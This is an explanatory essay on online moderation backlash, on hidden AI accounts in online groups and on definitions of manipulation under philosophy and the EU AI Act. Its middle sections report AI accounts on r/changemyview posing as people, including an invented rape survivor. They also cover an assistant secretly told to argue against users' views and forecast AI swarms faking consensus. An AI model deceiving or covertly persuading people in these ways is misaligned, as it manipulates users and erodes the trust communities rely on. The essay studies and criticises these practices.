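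In 2020 Reddit banned more than 2,000 communities in what became known as the Great Ban. *Investigating the heterogenous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences* (2024) reports that 15.6% of the affected users left Reddit. Those who stayed became 4.1% less toxic on average, though about 5% became much more toxic. *The Great Ban* (2024), which followed 13,963 people who stayed, calls this minority "resentful", a label based on their posts rather than on asking them how they felt.

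The Reddit users who became more toxic seem to have had little support from other users, unlike rioters in a crowd that has united against the police. Only 21% of them received positive feedback. But Reddit had closed the communities most likely to support them, so most of their readers now had no stake in the ban.

Some members may treat a ban as a chance to leave. *Does Content Moderation Lead Users Away from Fringe Movements?* (2025) examined r/exredpill, a forum for people trying to leave the "manosphere", a set of anti-feminist online movements that includes incels. When Reddit banned manosphere forums, the recovery forum gained activity and newcomers. There was little sign of this after quarantines. The increase after bans is the opposite of what we would expect if members had united behind the banned group, but it doesn't show what most of them did.

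A platform can also remove a group's leaders and leave its followers alone, which is closer to the advice in the policing research. Thomas and Wahedi (2023), in *Disrupting hate*, studied six occasions when Facebook removed several hundred core members of hate organisations at once. The researchers, who both worked for Facebook's owner Meta, tracked 26,359 people who had seen or responded to those members' posts. These people had been viewing an average of 4.9 hateful posts a day. That average fell by nearly half a post, even after allowing for the posts that disappeared with the leaders.

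The quarter who had viewed the most content from the removed members at first viewed and wrote more hateful content, but within two months they too were below their earlier level. All but one of the alternative statistical methods showed this initial increase. Even a fairly targeted sanction can anger the people closest to its targets, while the wider audience disengages. Facebook never removed a comparable audience in full, so the study can't show that doing so would have been worse.

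Twitter's bans after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 had a similar time course. The company suspended Trump and about 70,000 associated accounts. *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users* (Buntain and Snegovaya, 2025) followed 1,778 people who had given their usernames in an earlier survey, and estimated their politics from the news sites they linked to. Immediately after the bans, they shared links from more extreme sites, a shift about as large as moving from the *Washington Post* to *HuffPost*. Over the next year they drifted back towards the centre.

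The attack could have caused the first shift, but similar users on Reddit became less extreme at the time. That makes Twitter's bans a more likely cause, if the two groups would otherwise have reacted alike. Conservatives were also less likely to remain active on Twitter, so the later calm there may have come partly from people leaving.

### Removals with a reason

Most moderation is milder than a ban. A moderator or a program removes one post, sometimes with a message saying which rule it broke. *Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit* (2025) cites earlier research in which explanations made users less likely to break rules again. This supports the second half of the prediction, that people accept a sanction more easily when they know the reason for it.

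The kind of explanation seems to matter too. In *Who, Why, and How*, Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026) collected 11.8 million removal messages that Reddit users received between 2021 and 2025. They checked whether each user posted much less afterwards, kept having posts removed, or carried on without further trouble, which they counted as compliance. Repeat rule-breaking was less common after messages that were warm or reasoned about causes, and more common after long, elaborate ones, especially when the offence was serious. The long messages didn't necessarily cause the rule-breaking, because moderators may write more to users who already give them the most trouble.

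After a message from a bot, compliance was higher and the estimated chance that someone would largely stop posting was lower, by 7 percentage points compared with a message from an individual moderator and by 8.5 points compared with one from an account shared by a moderating team. Zhou and colleagues suggest that users take a bot's decision less personally. If so, the advice to send friendly officers in ordinary uniform may not apply to forums, where a message from a named moderator can feel like a personal judgement.

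However, bots and people handle different mixes of offences. More than half of the bots' messages concerned account problems, such as an account being too new to post, where the user can comply just by waiting. Only about 0.5% of the bots' messages concerned harmful or illegal content, compared with about 5% of the other messages. Bots still had the advantage when the researchers compared offences of the same type, but people may have dealt with the harder cases within each type. Every message also contained some explanation, so the study can't be used to compare explained removals with silent ones.

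Platforms can also step in before anyone has broken a rule. *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024) describes an experiment on Reddit in which some users saw guidance while writing a post. They submitted 13% fewer posts than the control group, but 5.8% more of their posts stayed up. Automatic removals fell by 34.9%, and other users reported their posts 9.4% less often. This is good evidence that early guidance reduces punishments. It doesn't show whether people felt better treated, and some who gave up on a post may have left annoyed.

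Reddit quarantined r/The_Donald to warn the whole community and give it a chance to reform, but the moderators used the time to prepare to leave the site.

None of these removal studies measured whether people thought the sanction was fair. *Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation* comes closer. Its participants acted as moderators and chose penalties for particular posts, and they supported harsher penalties for posts they found more hateful or offensive. This fits the idea that bystanders accept punishment when they can see what it is for. But the participants were judging strangers, and might have been less accepting if a platform had closed their own forum because of what other members wrote.

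### Forty-seven seconds to calm down

A platform could also delay an angry comment instead of removing it. *Queueing for Civility* (Verma, Islam and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that uses a word list to score each new comment for emotions such as anger and fear. The system also keeps a running estimate of the thread's emotional mix, based on the latest 100 comments. It delays any comment that would push anger above about 50% of the mix or fear above about 60%.

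The system rechecks the held comment whenever someone else posts, and publishes it once the thread is calmer. If the thread takes too long to calm down, the system prompts the writer to revise the comment. A comment that still scores too high stays unpublished, so for some people the delay would become a removal.

Verma and colleagues calculated what would have happened if the system had held some of the comments in 65 political Reddit threads from 2023 and 2024, which contained about 15,000 posts and interactions. They report that it would have held about 4% of comments for an average of 47 seconds, and reduced the spread of hate speech and anger by up to 15%.

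The replies in those threads were already written, so nobody experienced a delay, and no one could cool down, reword a comment or get angry about having to wait. The 15% is therefore a change in the software's own estimate of the thread's mood. Because the system holds comments back until that estimate improves, an improvement was to be expected.

The researchers also surveyed 20 Australians after showing them a video of the system. They report that 93.3% expected it to calm discussions, but no whole number of people out of 20 gives that percentage, so some presumably didn't answer. The two participants who said they usually felt frustrated on social media both expected the delay to frustrate them. Two people are too few to generalize from, but the system would hold comments from users like them most often.

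The design also has a fairness problem, because whether the system holds a comment depends partly on how angry other people in the thread have been. If two people wrote the same comment, the system might delay only the one posted during an argument. Users who realized this could reasonably feel that the platform was punishing them for other people's anger.

Researchers have studied live use of a slower kind of queue, in which a person approves each post. *Post Approvals in Online Communities* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) analysed 233,402 Facebook groups. After groups began to require approval, members shared fewer posts, but commented more on those that appeared and reported them less. Groups tended to introduce approval after a surge in activity and reports, and part of that surge would probably have subsided anyway. The improvement may also have come from people choosing which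 posts to approve, rather than from the wait.

A live trial of the 47-second delay would be fairly easy to run. A platform could delay a random half of the comments the software flags, then compare the two halves on how many people reworded their comments, how others replied and how many writers came back the next day.

### A crowd that can log off

Backlash should be weaker against online moderation than against policing, because closing a forum involves no physical force. Members don't see others injured, and they don't have to fight to protect the person next to them. They may still lose friends, an archive and a place to spend their evenings, and the Warwick experiment on filtering toxic posts suggests that losing hostile company can make people lonelier.

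Unlike people surrounded by riot police, members of an online community can also leave. A platform may therefore look calmer after a ban partly because its angriest users have gone, which makes the evidence harder to interpret. The people who left Reddit after the Great Ban had been more toxic than those who stayed. Researchers who follow only one site can't tell whether those who left gave up or regrouped elsewhere.

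Many users never find out about a sanction. Mastodon, a social network similar to X, consists of independent servers, and the administrator of one can block everybody on another. Colglazier, TeBlunthuis and Shaw (2024), in *The Effects of Group Sanctions on Participation and Toxicity*, studied 214 such blocks on Mastodon and a connected network. They compared users who had talked across a connection before it was blocked with similar users who had lost no connection. In their statistical model, a typical user on a blocked server went from 24.9 posts a week to 19.6 after the block, while the matched user made 22.8. Toxicity didn't measurably change on either side of the blocks.

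This punishment of a whole group drew no detectable backlash, but that is weaker evidence against the prediction than it looks, because users don't usually get a notification of the block or a reason for it. Someone who sees only that a few acquaintances have gone quiet can't judge the block unfair, so their lack of anger doesn't test the prediction.

Banning a forum also breaks up the crowd, because members lose the place where they would have learned that the others were just as angry. Backlash should therefore be most likely when a group has somewhere to regroup, as r/The_Donald did. But the r/Incels members had a new site too, so this can't be the whole explanation.

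Hostility sometimes rises after a platform punishes a group, mostly among a minority, and in the Facebook study it faded within two months. None of these studies made the central comparison, between punishing whole communities and punishing individuals for the same offence. The studies of bans also rely on what people posted, so they can't establish whether members thought the ban was unfair.

The effect on peaceful members is the least explored part of the prediction. In the r/The_Donald study, the 32% rise in toxicity covers only people who had written at least one toxic post before the move and at least one after it. It leaves out anyone who wrote toxic posts only after moving to the new site, and these are the people an unfair ban is supposed to win over.

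## Hidden AI accounts in online groups

People can change an online group by adding accounts that pass for human members but post text written by a language model. The best-documented case is an experiment on Reddit that users learned about only after it had ended.

### Four months on r/changemyview

On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their mind, they award its writer a "delta". Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich used 34 accounts to post AI-written replies there, without telling the users, the moderators or Reddit. The researchers have never made their names public.

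*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), a draft paper, describes the experiment. Some replies were based only on what the person had posted. For others, a language model first read the person's earlier posts and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. A third set came from a model trained on replies that had earned deltas, so that it would match the forum's style and unwritten norms.

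The personalised replies received a delta 18% of the time, the generic ones 17% and those in the forum's style 9%. Ordinary users' direct replies, which include offhand remarks, received one about 3% of the time. But the personalised replies did better than about 99% of individual users who commented regularly.

These figures may be too high. The researchers replied to 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because the rest were later deleted, and people who disliked a reply may have been more likely to delete their post. Profiling people, the most intrusive part of the experiment, added only one percentage point to the success rate, which could be chance. The model trained to sound like a member of the forum did worst.

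A delta records a change of opinion that someone announces in public. The researchers didn't measure emotion or check whether anyone still held the new opinion a week later.

The accounts also invented identities and personal experiences. One wrote as a man who had been a victim of statutory rape at 15. Others posed as a trauma counsellor, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) used a language model to classify 1,532 of the comments, and people checked samples of its work. About 43% of the comments claimed an identity and 65% appealed to personal experience. The 15.5% that appealed to what a wider social group believes or expects came closest to telling readers what "we" think. The analysis did not measure which comments changed minds.

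### The complaint and the response

The researchers disclosed the experiment to the moderators in March 2025, and the moderators announced it publicly on 26 April. In their post, *META* (2025), the CMV Mod Team wrote that they would have refused permission if asked. They had filed an ethics complaint and wanted the university to apologise, advise against publication and require researchers to get moderators' permission in future. They also objected that the researchers had switched to personalised arguments without going back to the ethics commission, which had authorised arguments based on values.

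The researchers replied that telling users about the AI would have made the study impossible, that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules, and that they had checked every comment for harm. However, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, they had told the profiling model that the users had given informed consent. This was false, and it undermines their defence.

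The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning. It also told the moderators that the project had produced important insights, that the risks were minimal and that suppressing publication would be disproportionate. It later told 404 Media that its ethics committee had advised the team beforehand to inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but that this advice wasn't binding. The researchers then decided not to publish. Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands. SWI swissinfo.ch reported concerns that profiling the users might have broken data protection law.

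The university's judgement that the risks were minimal is easier to defend for an individual reader than for the forum as a whole. Most people who read one misleading reply about teachers' pay come to no harm. But a real rape survivor who replied to the invented survivor would have been confiding in a program, and everyone on the forum now has a reason to doubt the next such story. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes Sara Gilbert, a researcher at Cornell, who asked whether the forum could still serve its purpose if people no longer trusted that they were talking to humans. Her worry is reasonable, but nobody seems to have measured whether people took part less afterwards.

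### From one false member to a false majority

Jaidka and Ahmed analysed 1,532 comments from 1,515 discussions, so almost every discussion contained only one of them. The Zurich experiment therefore tested hidden AI accounts arguing individually, not posing together as a crowd.

A fake crowd could influence people differently. In the social identity view, people learn what their group feels and does from those they take to be fellow members, and these apparent members can be fake, like the programmed dots in the Science Museum.

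Suppose 40 supporters of a football club are discussing a rise in ticket prices. Twelve are furious and 28 are mildly annoyed. If 20 fake accounts join and all write furious posts, 32 of the 60 apparent participants will seem furious, and the minority view will look like the majority's.

This can affect Dan, one of the mildly annoyed supporters, even if he doesn't catch anyone's anger. He may conclude that other fans see the price rise as an insult, start to see it that way himself and become angry. If enough people react like Dan, the group will share a real collective emotion, even though the accounts that started it felt nothing.

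False accounts could also make an angry group seem calm. For example, coordinated chat agents might lead a courier with a pay complaint to think that no one else shared it.

The same theory implies that the accounts' influence would be limited. Supporters might ignore accounts that urged them to attack their own players, just as nobody in St Pauls joined the attack on the bus. Twenty strangers would also stand out in a small forum where people have known each other for years. If the supporters found out that the accounts were AI, they would presumably stop treating them as members and turn on whoever ran them.

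### The warning about AI swarms

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn about false crowds on a much larger scale in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, which *Science* published in 2026. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have persistent identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying what they say, adapt to people's responses, need little human supervision and can work across several platforms.

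Schroeder and colleagues are most worried about "synthetic consensus". Agents in many separate communities could express the same view in each community's style, and like each other's posts, until it seemed that most people agreed. They argue that people then change their opinions more to match their peers than in response to evidence. They are mainly concerned with opinions and norms, but the example of Dan suggests that the same process could work for feelings.

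Much of this is a forecast, including the possibilities that one person could run thousands of adaptive personas and that swarms could gradually change a community's culture. Schroeder and colleagues call the harms "conditional claims" that depend on how platforms rank posts, earn money and moderate. A later paper, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), states that the components are emerging but that nobody has shown that fully autonomous swarms are widely used. It distinguishes them from sets of AI-written personas that people still direct, which are common enough that AI companies already report on them.

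The main precedent that Schroeder and colleagues cite is the large network of fake Twitter accounts that the Russian Internet Research Agency ran in 2016. One per cent of users accounted for 70% of the exposure to its content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues point out that the agency also wanted to spread distrust, and that AI could remove the cost and slowness of employing people to write posts. But cheaper writing helps only if a shortage of posts was the problem, and the agency's larger problem may have been that few people outside a small group saw them.

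### Posing as Americans worried about their electricity bills

OpenAI's threat report for June 2026, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, describes two operations that people still directed. OpenAI had banned two clusters of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. One cluster posed as Americans from various backgrounds and produced comments and cartoons claiming that AI data centres were raising ordinary families' electricity bills. Accounts on X that were probably fake posted this material alongside links to real news stories. The second cluster attacked American tariffs and technology policy.

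The first cluster's operators also tried to create a false audience for one person. They posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States, including students, mothers and clerks, and encouraged a former Chinese police officer living there to talk about the country's "dark side". OpenAI calls this tactic novel. It resembles the fake crowd in the ticket-price example, except that this crowd was meant to influence a speaker.

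Neither operation spread far. OpenAI found no evidence that the data-centre campaign had spread meaningfully beyond its own accounts. Most of the second cluster's posts got little or no engagement, and OpenAI put it in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale, which rates operations by how far they spread. OpenAI has a stake in both cases, since it needs data centres and accounts linked to the second cluster were spreading false claims about OpenAI's security. That gives it more reason to exaggerate the threat than to play it down, which makes its finding of low reach more believable.

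Other operations have reached more people. Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* describes one whose Telegram channels had roughly 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, although most of its posts elsewhere got few views. In OpenAI's earlier report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, some posts from the same AI-generated batch got tens of thousands of views while others got almost none. OpenAI concluded that the use of AI didn't determine how far a post spread.

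Operators can also fake popularity. Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg report that Russian operators used bots to inflate the view counts of posts before the American midterm elections. Some of the posts were AI-made videos of actors and musicians attacking Democrats. A high view count can make a post look popular without any fake comments, but it doesn't show how many real people watched or what they felt. Renée DiResta, who studies influence operations, concludes that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but that it remains unclear whether these campaigns influence public opinion (DiResta, 2026, *Production, Persuasion, and Power*).

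Low reach is reassuring for a national debate, but less so for small groups. Twenty accounts in a forum of 60 people would not register on a scale that measures spread across platforms, but they could still be a third of the forum's participants.

### Eight weeks with a biased assistant

A large experiment suggests that covert persuasion is also difficult when the AI has plenty of time with each person. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recruited 3,160 registered voters to use an AI assistant the researchers had built. After four weeks of normal use, they secretly instructed one group's assistant to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The other participants kept the normal assistant, and at the end of the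 eight weeks some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Change on a three-question scale, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Typical length of the persuasive text | 54 words per conversation | 212 words |

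The single percentage point is indistinguishable from zero, and the effect on the three-question scale is only just statistically significant.

One reason is that the subject rarely came up. The assistant raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never encountered the message, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. But rarity explains only part of the result, because the effect was small even among people who did get the message. Velez and colleagues estimate it at 0.068 standard deviations, only about a fifth of the open conversation's effect. People whose habits gave the assistant more openings weren't persuaded any more than the rest.

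Users also seem to have been a little suspicious. They rated their assistant as slightly more biased, and were slightly less willing to keep using it, than people who had the normal assistant. They all knew they were in a study and might see persuasive information, which may have made them more alert than ordinary customers.

These results conflict less with Zurich's than they seem to. On r/changemyview, people had asked for arguments against their opinion and got a full reply on that subject, so the Zurich experiment was more like the open conversation. Its accounts hid their identity but argued openly, while the assistant hid that it was arguing.

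### Does an apparent majority work?

Neither experiment can show whether a fake crowd would work, because a private assistant is only one speaker and its users know it is a program. If it mentions that basic income has drawbacks, they learn nothing about what their friends or fellow party members think. But 20 accounts that make the same remark in a supporters' forum seem to be 20 supporters. They also don't have to wait for the subject to come up, because the members are already there to talk about the club.

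In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024), 94 people discussed two social topics with one, three or five AI agents. Groups of agents exerted more social influence and changed opinions more than a single agent did, and some participants who talked to three or five said they had wanted to belong to the group. This supports the idea that the number of agents matters, but 94 people is a small sample for comparing three group sizes. Five agents can also raise more arguments than one, so participants may have responded to the arguments rather than to the majority.

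*Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes a design that separates some of these possibilities. Each participant chatted with three agents over several rounds. In one version, all three agents disagreed with the participant throughout. In another, one disagreed and two supported the participant. In the third, one agent disagreed at first and the others gradually joined it, as if a view were spreading through the group. Participants recorded their opinion and confidence after each round. Researchers could use the same design to track anger by adding a question about it.

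The closest evidence on emotion is the X experiment in which extra hostile posts from people's own political side made them angrier. Real people had written those posts, but the altered feed made the reader's side look more hostile than it was, as false accounts would. The experiment couldn't show how much of the anger came from that impression and how much from the posts' content.

A better test would keep the arguments the same and vary only how many accounts appeared to make them and whether those accounts looked like members or outsiders. Researchers would ask people what they felt and, separately, what they thought the group felt. If the identity explanation of false majorities is right, people's estimates of the group's feelings should change before their own feelings do, and mainly when the accounts look like members. Participants could consent in advance, knowing that some accounts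 might be fake, a choice the users of r/changemyview were never given.

### Mistaking real anger for fake

Fear of hidden AI accounts can harm groups of real people. Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to look for suspicious coordination instead of judging what posts say, but they admit that genuine grassroots campaigns also come in sudden bursts. They also warn that people could discredit opponents by falsely calling them bots.

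The data-centre campaign shows how easily this could happen. OpenAI acknowledges that the operators were exploiting existing public concerns in a legitimate debate. A family whose electricity bill has gone up has the same complaint whether or not someone in China has been posting about it, but an electricity company could now cite the fake accounts to dismiss the whole protest. The protesters would then see an outside power treating all of them as illegitimate because of a few accounts. According to the elaborated social identity model, such treatment is likely to make a crowd angrier and more united.

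## When influencing a group becomes manipulating it

The Zurich researchers hid from Reddit users that they were arguing with a machine, and most people would probably call that manipulation. Other cases are harder to classify, such as a street lamp that turns orange to calm a crowd of drinkers, a chat agent that cheers up an angry courier, or a feed with fewer insults. The label matters because people usually mean it as a criticism, and because EU law bans some manipulative uses of AI.

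The philosopher Robert Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, describes manipulation as a way of getting people to do something they weren't initially inclined to do. Good arguments and threats can do that too, so a definition has to separate manipulation from both. The March 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) reviews the main proposed definitions and the objections to them.

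### Four accounts and their counterexamples

The account of manipulation as hidden influence fits technology most easily. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, call manipulation "the covert subversion of another person's decision-making power". Someone who persuades you appeals openly to your judgement, and someone who coerces you takes away your acceptable options. A manipulator leaves you your options but exploits a weakness in how you choose between them. In one of their examples, Uber's app could tell drivers who tried to stop work that they were only $10 short of making $330. The target was arbitrary, but people care about reaching goals, and Uber used that to keep them driving.

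Nagging is a problem for this account. A teenager who asks for a new phone forty times isn't hiding anything, nor is a friend who sulks until she gets her way, yet people call both manipulative. Radim Belohrad and Gregory Whitfield have suggested that manipulators hide their intention, or can at least plausibly deny it. This fits a false friend who gives biased advice, but not the teenager, because everyone in the house knows what the teenager wants.

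Other philosophers hold that manipulation bypasses reason. Subliminal advertising would fit this definition if it worked as people imagine, because a message too brief to notice would make you buy a drink without thinking. But guilt trips are also manipulative, and people subjected to them do think, often for days. If "bypassing" instead means any influence other than rational argument, the definition is too broad, because it would count showing people graphic pictures of what smoking does and wearing a suit to an interview as manipulation.

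Massimo Renzo argues that manipulators use people's reasoning rather than bypass it, interfering with it so that people respond badly to the reasons they have. This explains the guilt trip but doesn't settle which reasons count. A man in an angry crowd may have a reason to go home, because he could get hurt, and a reason to stay, because he is right about the grievance. A system that calms him helps him act on one reason at the expense of the other.

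Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulation is a form of trickery. A manipulator may give someone a false belief, as a liar does, but may also draw their attention to something that hardly matters or produce an emotion that doesn't suit the situation. Shakespeare's Iago does all three to Othello. *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes the trickery account as the most influential one, but rejects it.

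Emotional blackmail is a difficult case here because the threat, such as "Come to the wedding or I'll never speak to you again", may be true, and the person who gives in needn't have any false beliefs. In 2025 Noggle replied that giving in is a mistake because the person acts against their own better judgement, as people do when they have another drink they know they shouldn't. But plenty of people who go to the wedding have sensibly decided that a dull afternoon is better than a feud.

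Such cases are easier to explain if manipulation is a kind of pressure, stronger than persuasion and weaker than coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a patient who isn't convinced he needs a drug but takes it because his doctor would be upset if he refused. Iago is a counterexample to this account, because he manipulates Othello by dropping a handkerchief where it will mislead him, and Othello feels no pressure. Most defenders of the pressure view therefore claim only that pressure is one way to manipulate people. Joel Rudinow and others have included both trickery and pressure in a single definition, which covers most of the examples but doesn't explain what the two have in common.

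All these examples involve people with intentions. But software that tests thousands of messages and keeps the ones that calm a group may end up using guilt trips that nobody chose. Michael Klenk's definition covers this case better than most. He thinks manipulators are negligent because they want a result and disregard whether their method shows people any real reason to think, feel or act that way. Koch and colleagues' proposed network of chat agents fits this description closely, since it would rate a joke that cheered up an underpaid courier as highly as an explanation of her pay slip.

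### When an emotional appeal is fair

A colleague who has checked the pay slips might tell Marta, the courier whose company docked her pay, "They've done it to nine of us. You should be furious." He is trying to make her angrier, but he isn't manipulating her, because he has told her the facts and her anger would fit them. If he had made up the other eight couriers, he would be tricking her. On Noggle's account, the fault lies in producing an emotion that is inappropriate to the situation or out of proportion to it.

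The same test applies to calming people down. A message that the company has found a payroll error and will refund everyone on Friday addresses the reason people are angry. A joke about restaurant queues might reduce the anger without addressing its cause, possibly by turning Marta's attention to something less important, which Noggle counts as a fault in itself.

Philosophers disagree about whether manipulators must believe that the feeling they produce is unwarranted, as one version of the trickery account holds, or whether it must be unwarranted in fact, as another holds. If Marta's managers sincerely but wrongly believe the deductions were fair, their soothing messages are manipulative only on the second version.

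This disagreement matters more with crowds, because marchers and police often disagree about what the marchers are entitled to do. Anyone who uses a system to calm a march without looking into the marchers' complaint has in effect sided with the police, whether or not they meant to.

The political theorist Keith Dowding would add a condition from his ideal of democratic persuasion, that people appeal only to emotions they share. Software can hardly meet it, since a program that writes "that must be exhausting" presumably isn't exhausted on Marta's behalf. But a bored call-centre employee wouldn't meet it either, so the condition seems too strict for everyday use.

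Plainly manipulative influence can also be justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. Few philosophers would condemn him. A more common view is that manipulation is usually wrong to some extent, but that other considerations can outweigh this. On that view, preventing a stabbing outside a bar could justify lamps whose purpose nobody knew. It would still be better to put up a sign explaining their purpose if the lamps worked just as well with one.

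### What changes when the target is a group

Unanimous consent is harder to get from larger groups. If each member of a forum has a 95% chance of agreeing to an intervention, and they decide independently, two members will both agree about 90% of the time, but all 50 members of a larger forum will agree only about 8% of the time. Requiring everyone's consent would therefore let one person block almost any intervention, while requiring only a majority's consent would impose the intervention on people who had refused it.

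Letting people opt out solves only part of the problem. Someone who dislikes a calmer feed can uninstall it, but she will still read posts by friends who keep it, and the feed may change how they write.

Someone, such as a forum's moderators or a city council, could also give permission on the group's behalf. This permission counts for more if members can find out about it and object, and for very little if it comes from the other side of the dispute, such as the company that docked Marta's pay.

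The effect on each person can also be too small to notice. Suppose 10,000 couriers each have a 10% chance of joining a strike, and chat agents lower that chance to 9%. The strike loses about 100 of its expected 1,000 participants, and no courier can tell whether he is one of the 100. If the agents did this secretly or by misleading people, it would still be manipulation on the hidden-influence and trickery accounts, which define manipulation by how an influence works, not by how strong it is. The size of the effect matters for the harm, which here falls mainly on the strike as a whole.

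The operator may not be able to name anyone the system influences. Galič argued that data protection law is hard to apply to a system that assigns a mood to a street instead of a person. Consent is also hard to obtain, since a city can't ask permission from everyone who walks past.

Groups can also be deceived in a way that a person alone can't, because a false impression of the group can mislead all its members at once. This doesn't require a false statement. If 12 of 40 football supporters are furious and a platform shows everyone only those 12 people's posts, every reader gets the wrong idea of how angry the group is, even though the posts are genuine.

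If enough of the other 28 then become furious too, the false belief comes true. This can still count as manipulation on the trickery account, because their anger grew out of a belief that was false when they formed it. But someone who measured the group's mood afterwards would find that it matched the belief.

Correcting the impression may take more than telling each member privately. A supporter who learns from a private message that 20 of the accounts were fake no longer believes that most fans are furious. But she doesn't know whether the others got the message, so she may still expect them to act as if most fans were furious. A public announcement should work better, because each member can see that the others could read it too.

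### Four cases

The accounts give different answers for the systems that try to steer groups.

| | Hidden influence | Bypassing reason | Trickery | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street lighting | Yes, if nobody explains it | Mostly | Only if people have good reason to be angry | No |
| Chat agents with a hidden channel | Yes | Partly | Yes, if they make a justified complaint look isolated | Possibly |
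| Feeds re-ranked with consent | No, if people know what the ranking does | Partly | Only if the new feed misrepresents the group | No |
| AI accounts posing as people | Yes, about who is speaking | Not if they give arguments | Yes | Only if many act together |

Definitions of manipulation conflict most over the lamps. Visitors to Stratumseind could see the light, but no sign explained its purpose. If orange light calms people at all, it does so without giving them a reason to be calm, which looks like bypassing their reasoning. But it doesn't make anyone believe anything false, and calm is a reasonable way to feel on a night out. Even Susser and colleagues consider only some "nudges" (small changes that steer people's choices) manipulative. With a sign, the lamps seem no worse than soft music in a restaurant. The same lamps would be harder to defend above a protest, because the protesters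 might be right to be angry.

The city can't defend itself by saying that street lamps have to be some colour, and a platform can't by saying that a feed has to have some order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers this kind of argument with the example of a crowded subway car. Passengers can't avoid bumping into each other, but that doesn't excuse a man on his way to a job interview who deliberately bumps a rival candidate out of the door.

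Chat agents that coordinate in secret are manipulative by almost any definition. Marta can read each message and think about it, so the agents don't bypass her reasoning, but they mislead her by making coordinated conversations look independent. Telling the couriers that the assistants share notes on their moods would make the influence less hidden, but it wouldn't excuse using the assistants to make nine people with the same complaint each think they were the only one. A single assistant that openly offers a frustrated shopper an alternative product doesn't deceive the shopper in this way.

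Re-ranking people's feeds isn't manipulation if they chose it knowing what it does, even though they can't see each change as it happens. But their consent has to be specific. An offer to improve someone's social media experience, like the one in the Warwick study's adverts, isn't specific enough, because people can't tell from it that posts will disappear.

Whether such a feed misleads its readers is a separate question that depends on how the group actually feels. A few very active users write much of the hostile material online, so a feed with less of it may give a truer picture of the group. But if most members really are angry, the same ranking would give a false picture. The platform could tell the difference only if it knew the group's mood from some other source.

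The accounts on r/changemyview are the clearest case of manipulation, and trickery explains why better than hidden influence does. The accounts argued openly and hid only their identity. Hiding it matters a great deal when an account tells a story about surviving rape, because the reader has to trust the person telling it, but hardly matters for a purely logical argument, which is as good from a machine as from a person.

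### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned certain uses of AI since February 2025. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) break the ban on manipulation into four conditions, and all four have to hold:

1. Somebody sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
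3. The techniques aim to distort the behaviour of "a person or a group of persons", or have that effect. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
4. This causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

The European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But they resemble philosophical accounts of manipulation, since subliminal techniques bypass reason and deceptive ones trick people. The Commission also distinguishes manipulation from lawful persuasion mainly by whether the influence is hidden. It discusses pressure less, although the ban can cover influence that people notice but can't resist.

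The ban can apply to unintentional manipulation, such as when a system learns manipulative techniques by itself, as chat agents that improve by trial and error might. It doesn't apply to incidental manipulation if the provider has taken suitable precautions against harm.

*Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, describes the law's underlying goal as protecting people's ability to make autonomous decisions. Changing how a group feels therefore breaks the law only if it impairs people's decision-making, which the European Commission takes to include how they form opinions and beliefs.

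The Stratumseind lamps would almost certainly pass. Lamps on a preset programme may not count as AI. The guidelines do mention background sounds and images that alter people's moods, but their example is a system that makes people anxious enough to cause significant harm, whereas making a Saturday-night crowd slightly calmer harms nobody.

Re-ranking with consent would pass too, since the European Commission treats recommendations as persuasion when the algorithm is transparent and users can control it. A platform that secretly pushed hostile posts up people's feeds would be harder to defend. But a regulator would have to show significant harm, and slightly colder feelings towards the other party, as in Piccardi's experiment, would hardly be enough.

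AI accounts that pose as people use a deceptive technique, so whether this ban covers them depends on the harm. The European Commission counts inciting violence against minorities as significant harm. Changing somebody's mind about teachers' pay would probably fall well short. Regardless of harm, the Act separately requires providers to design AI systems that interact with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI.

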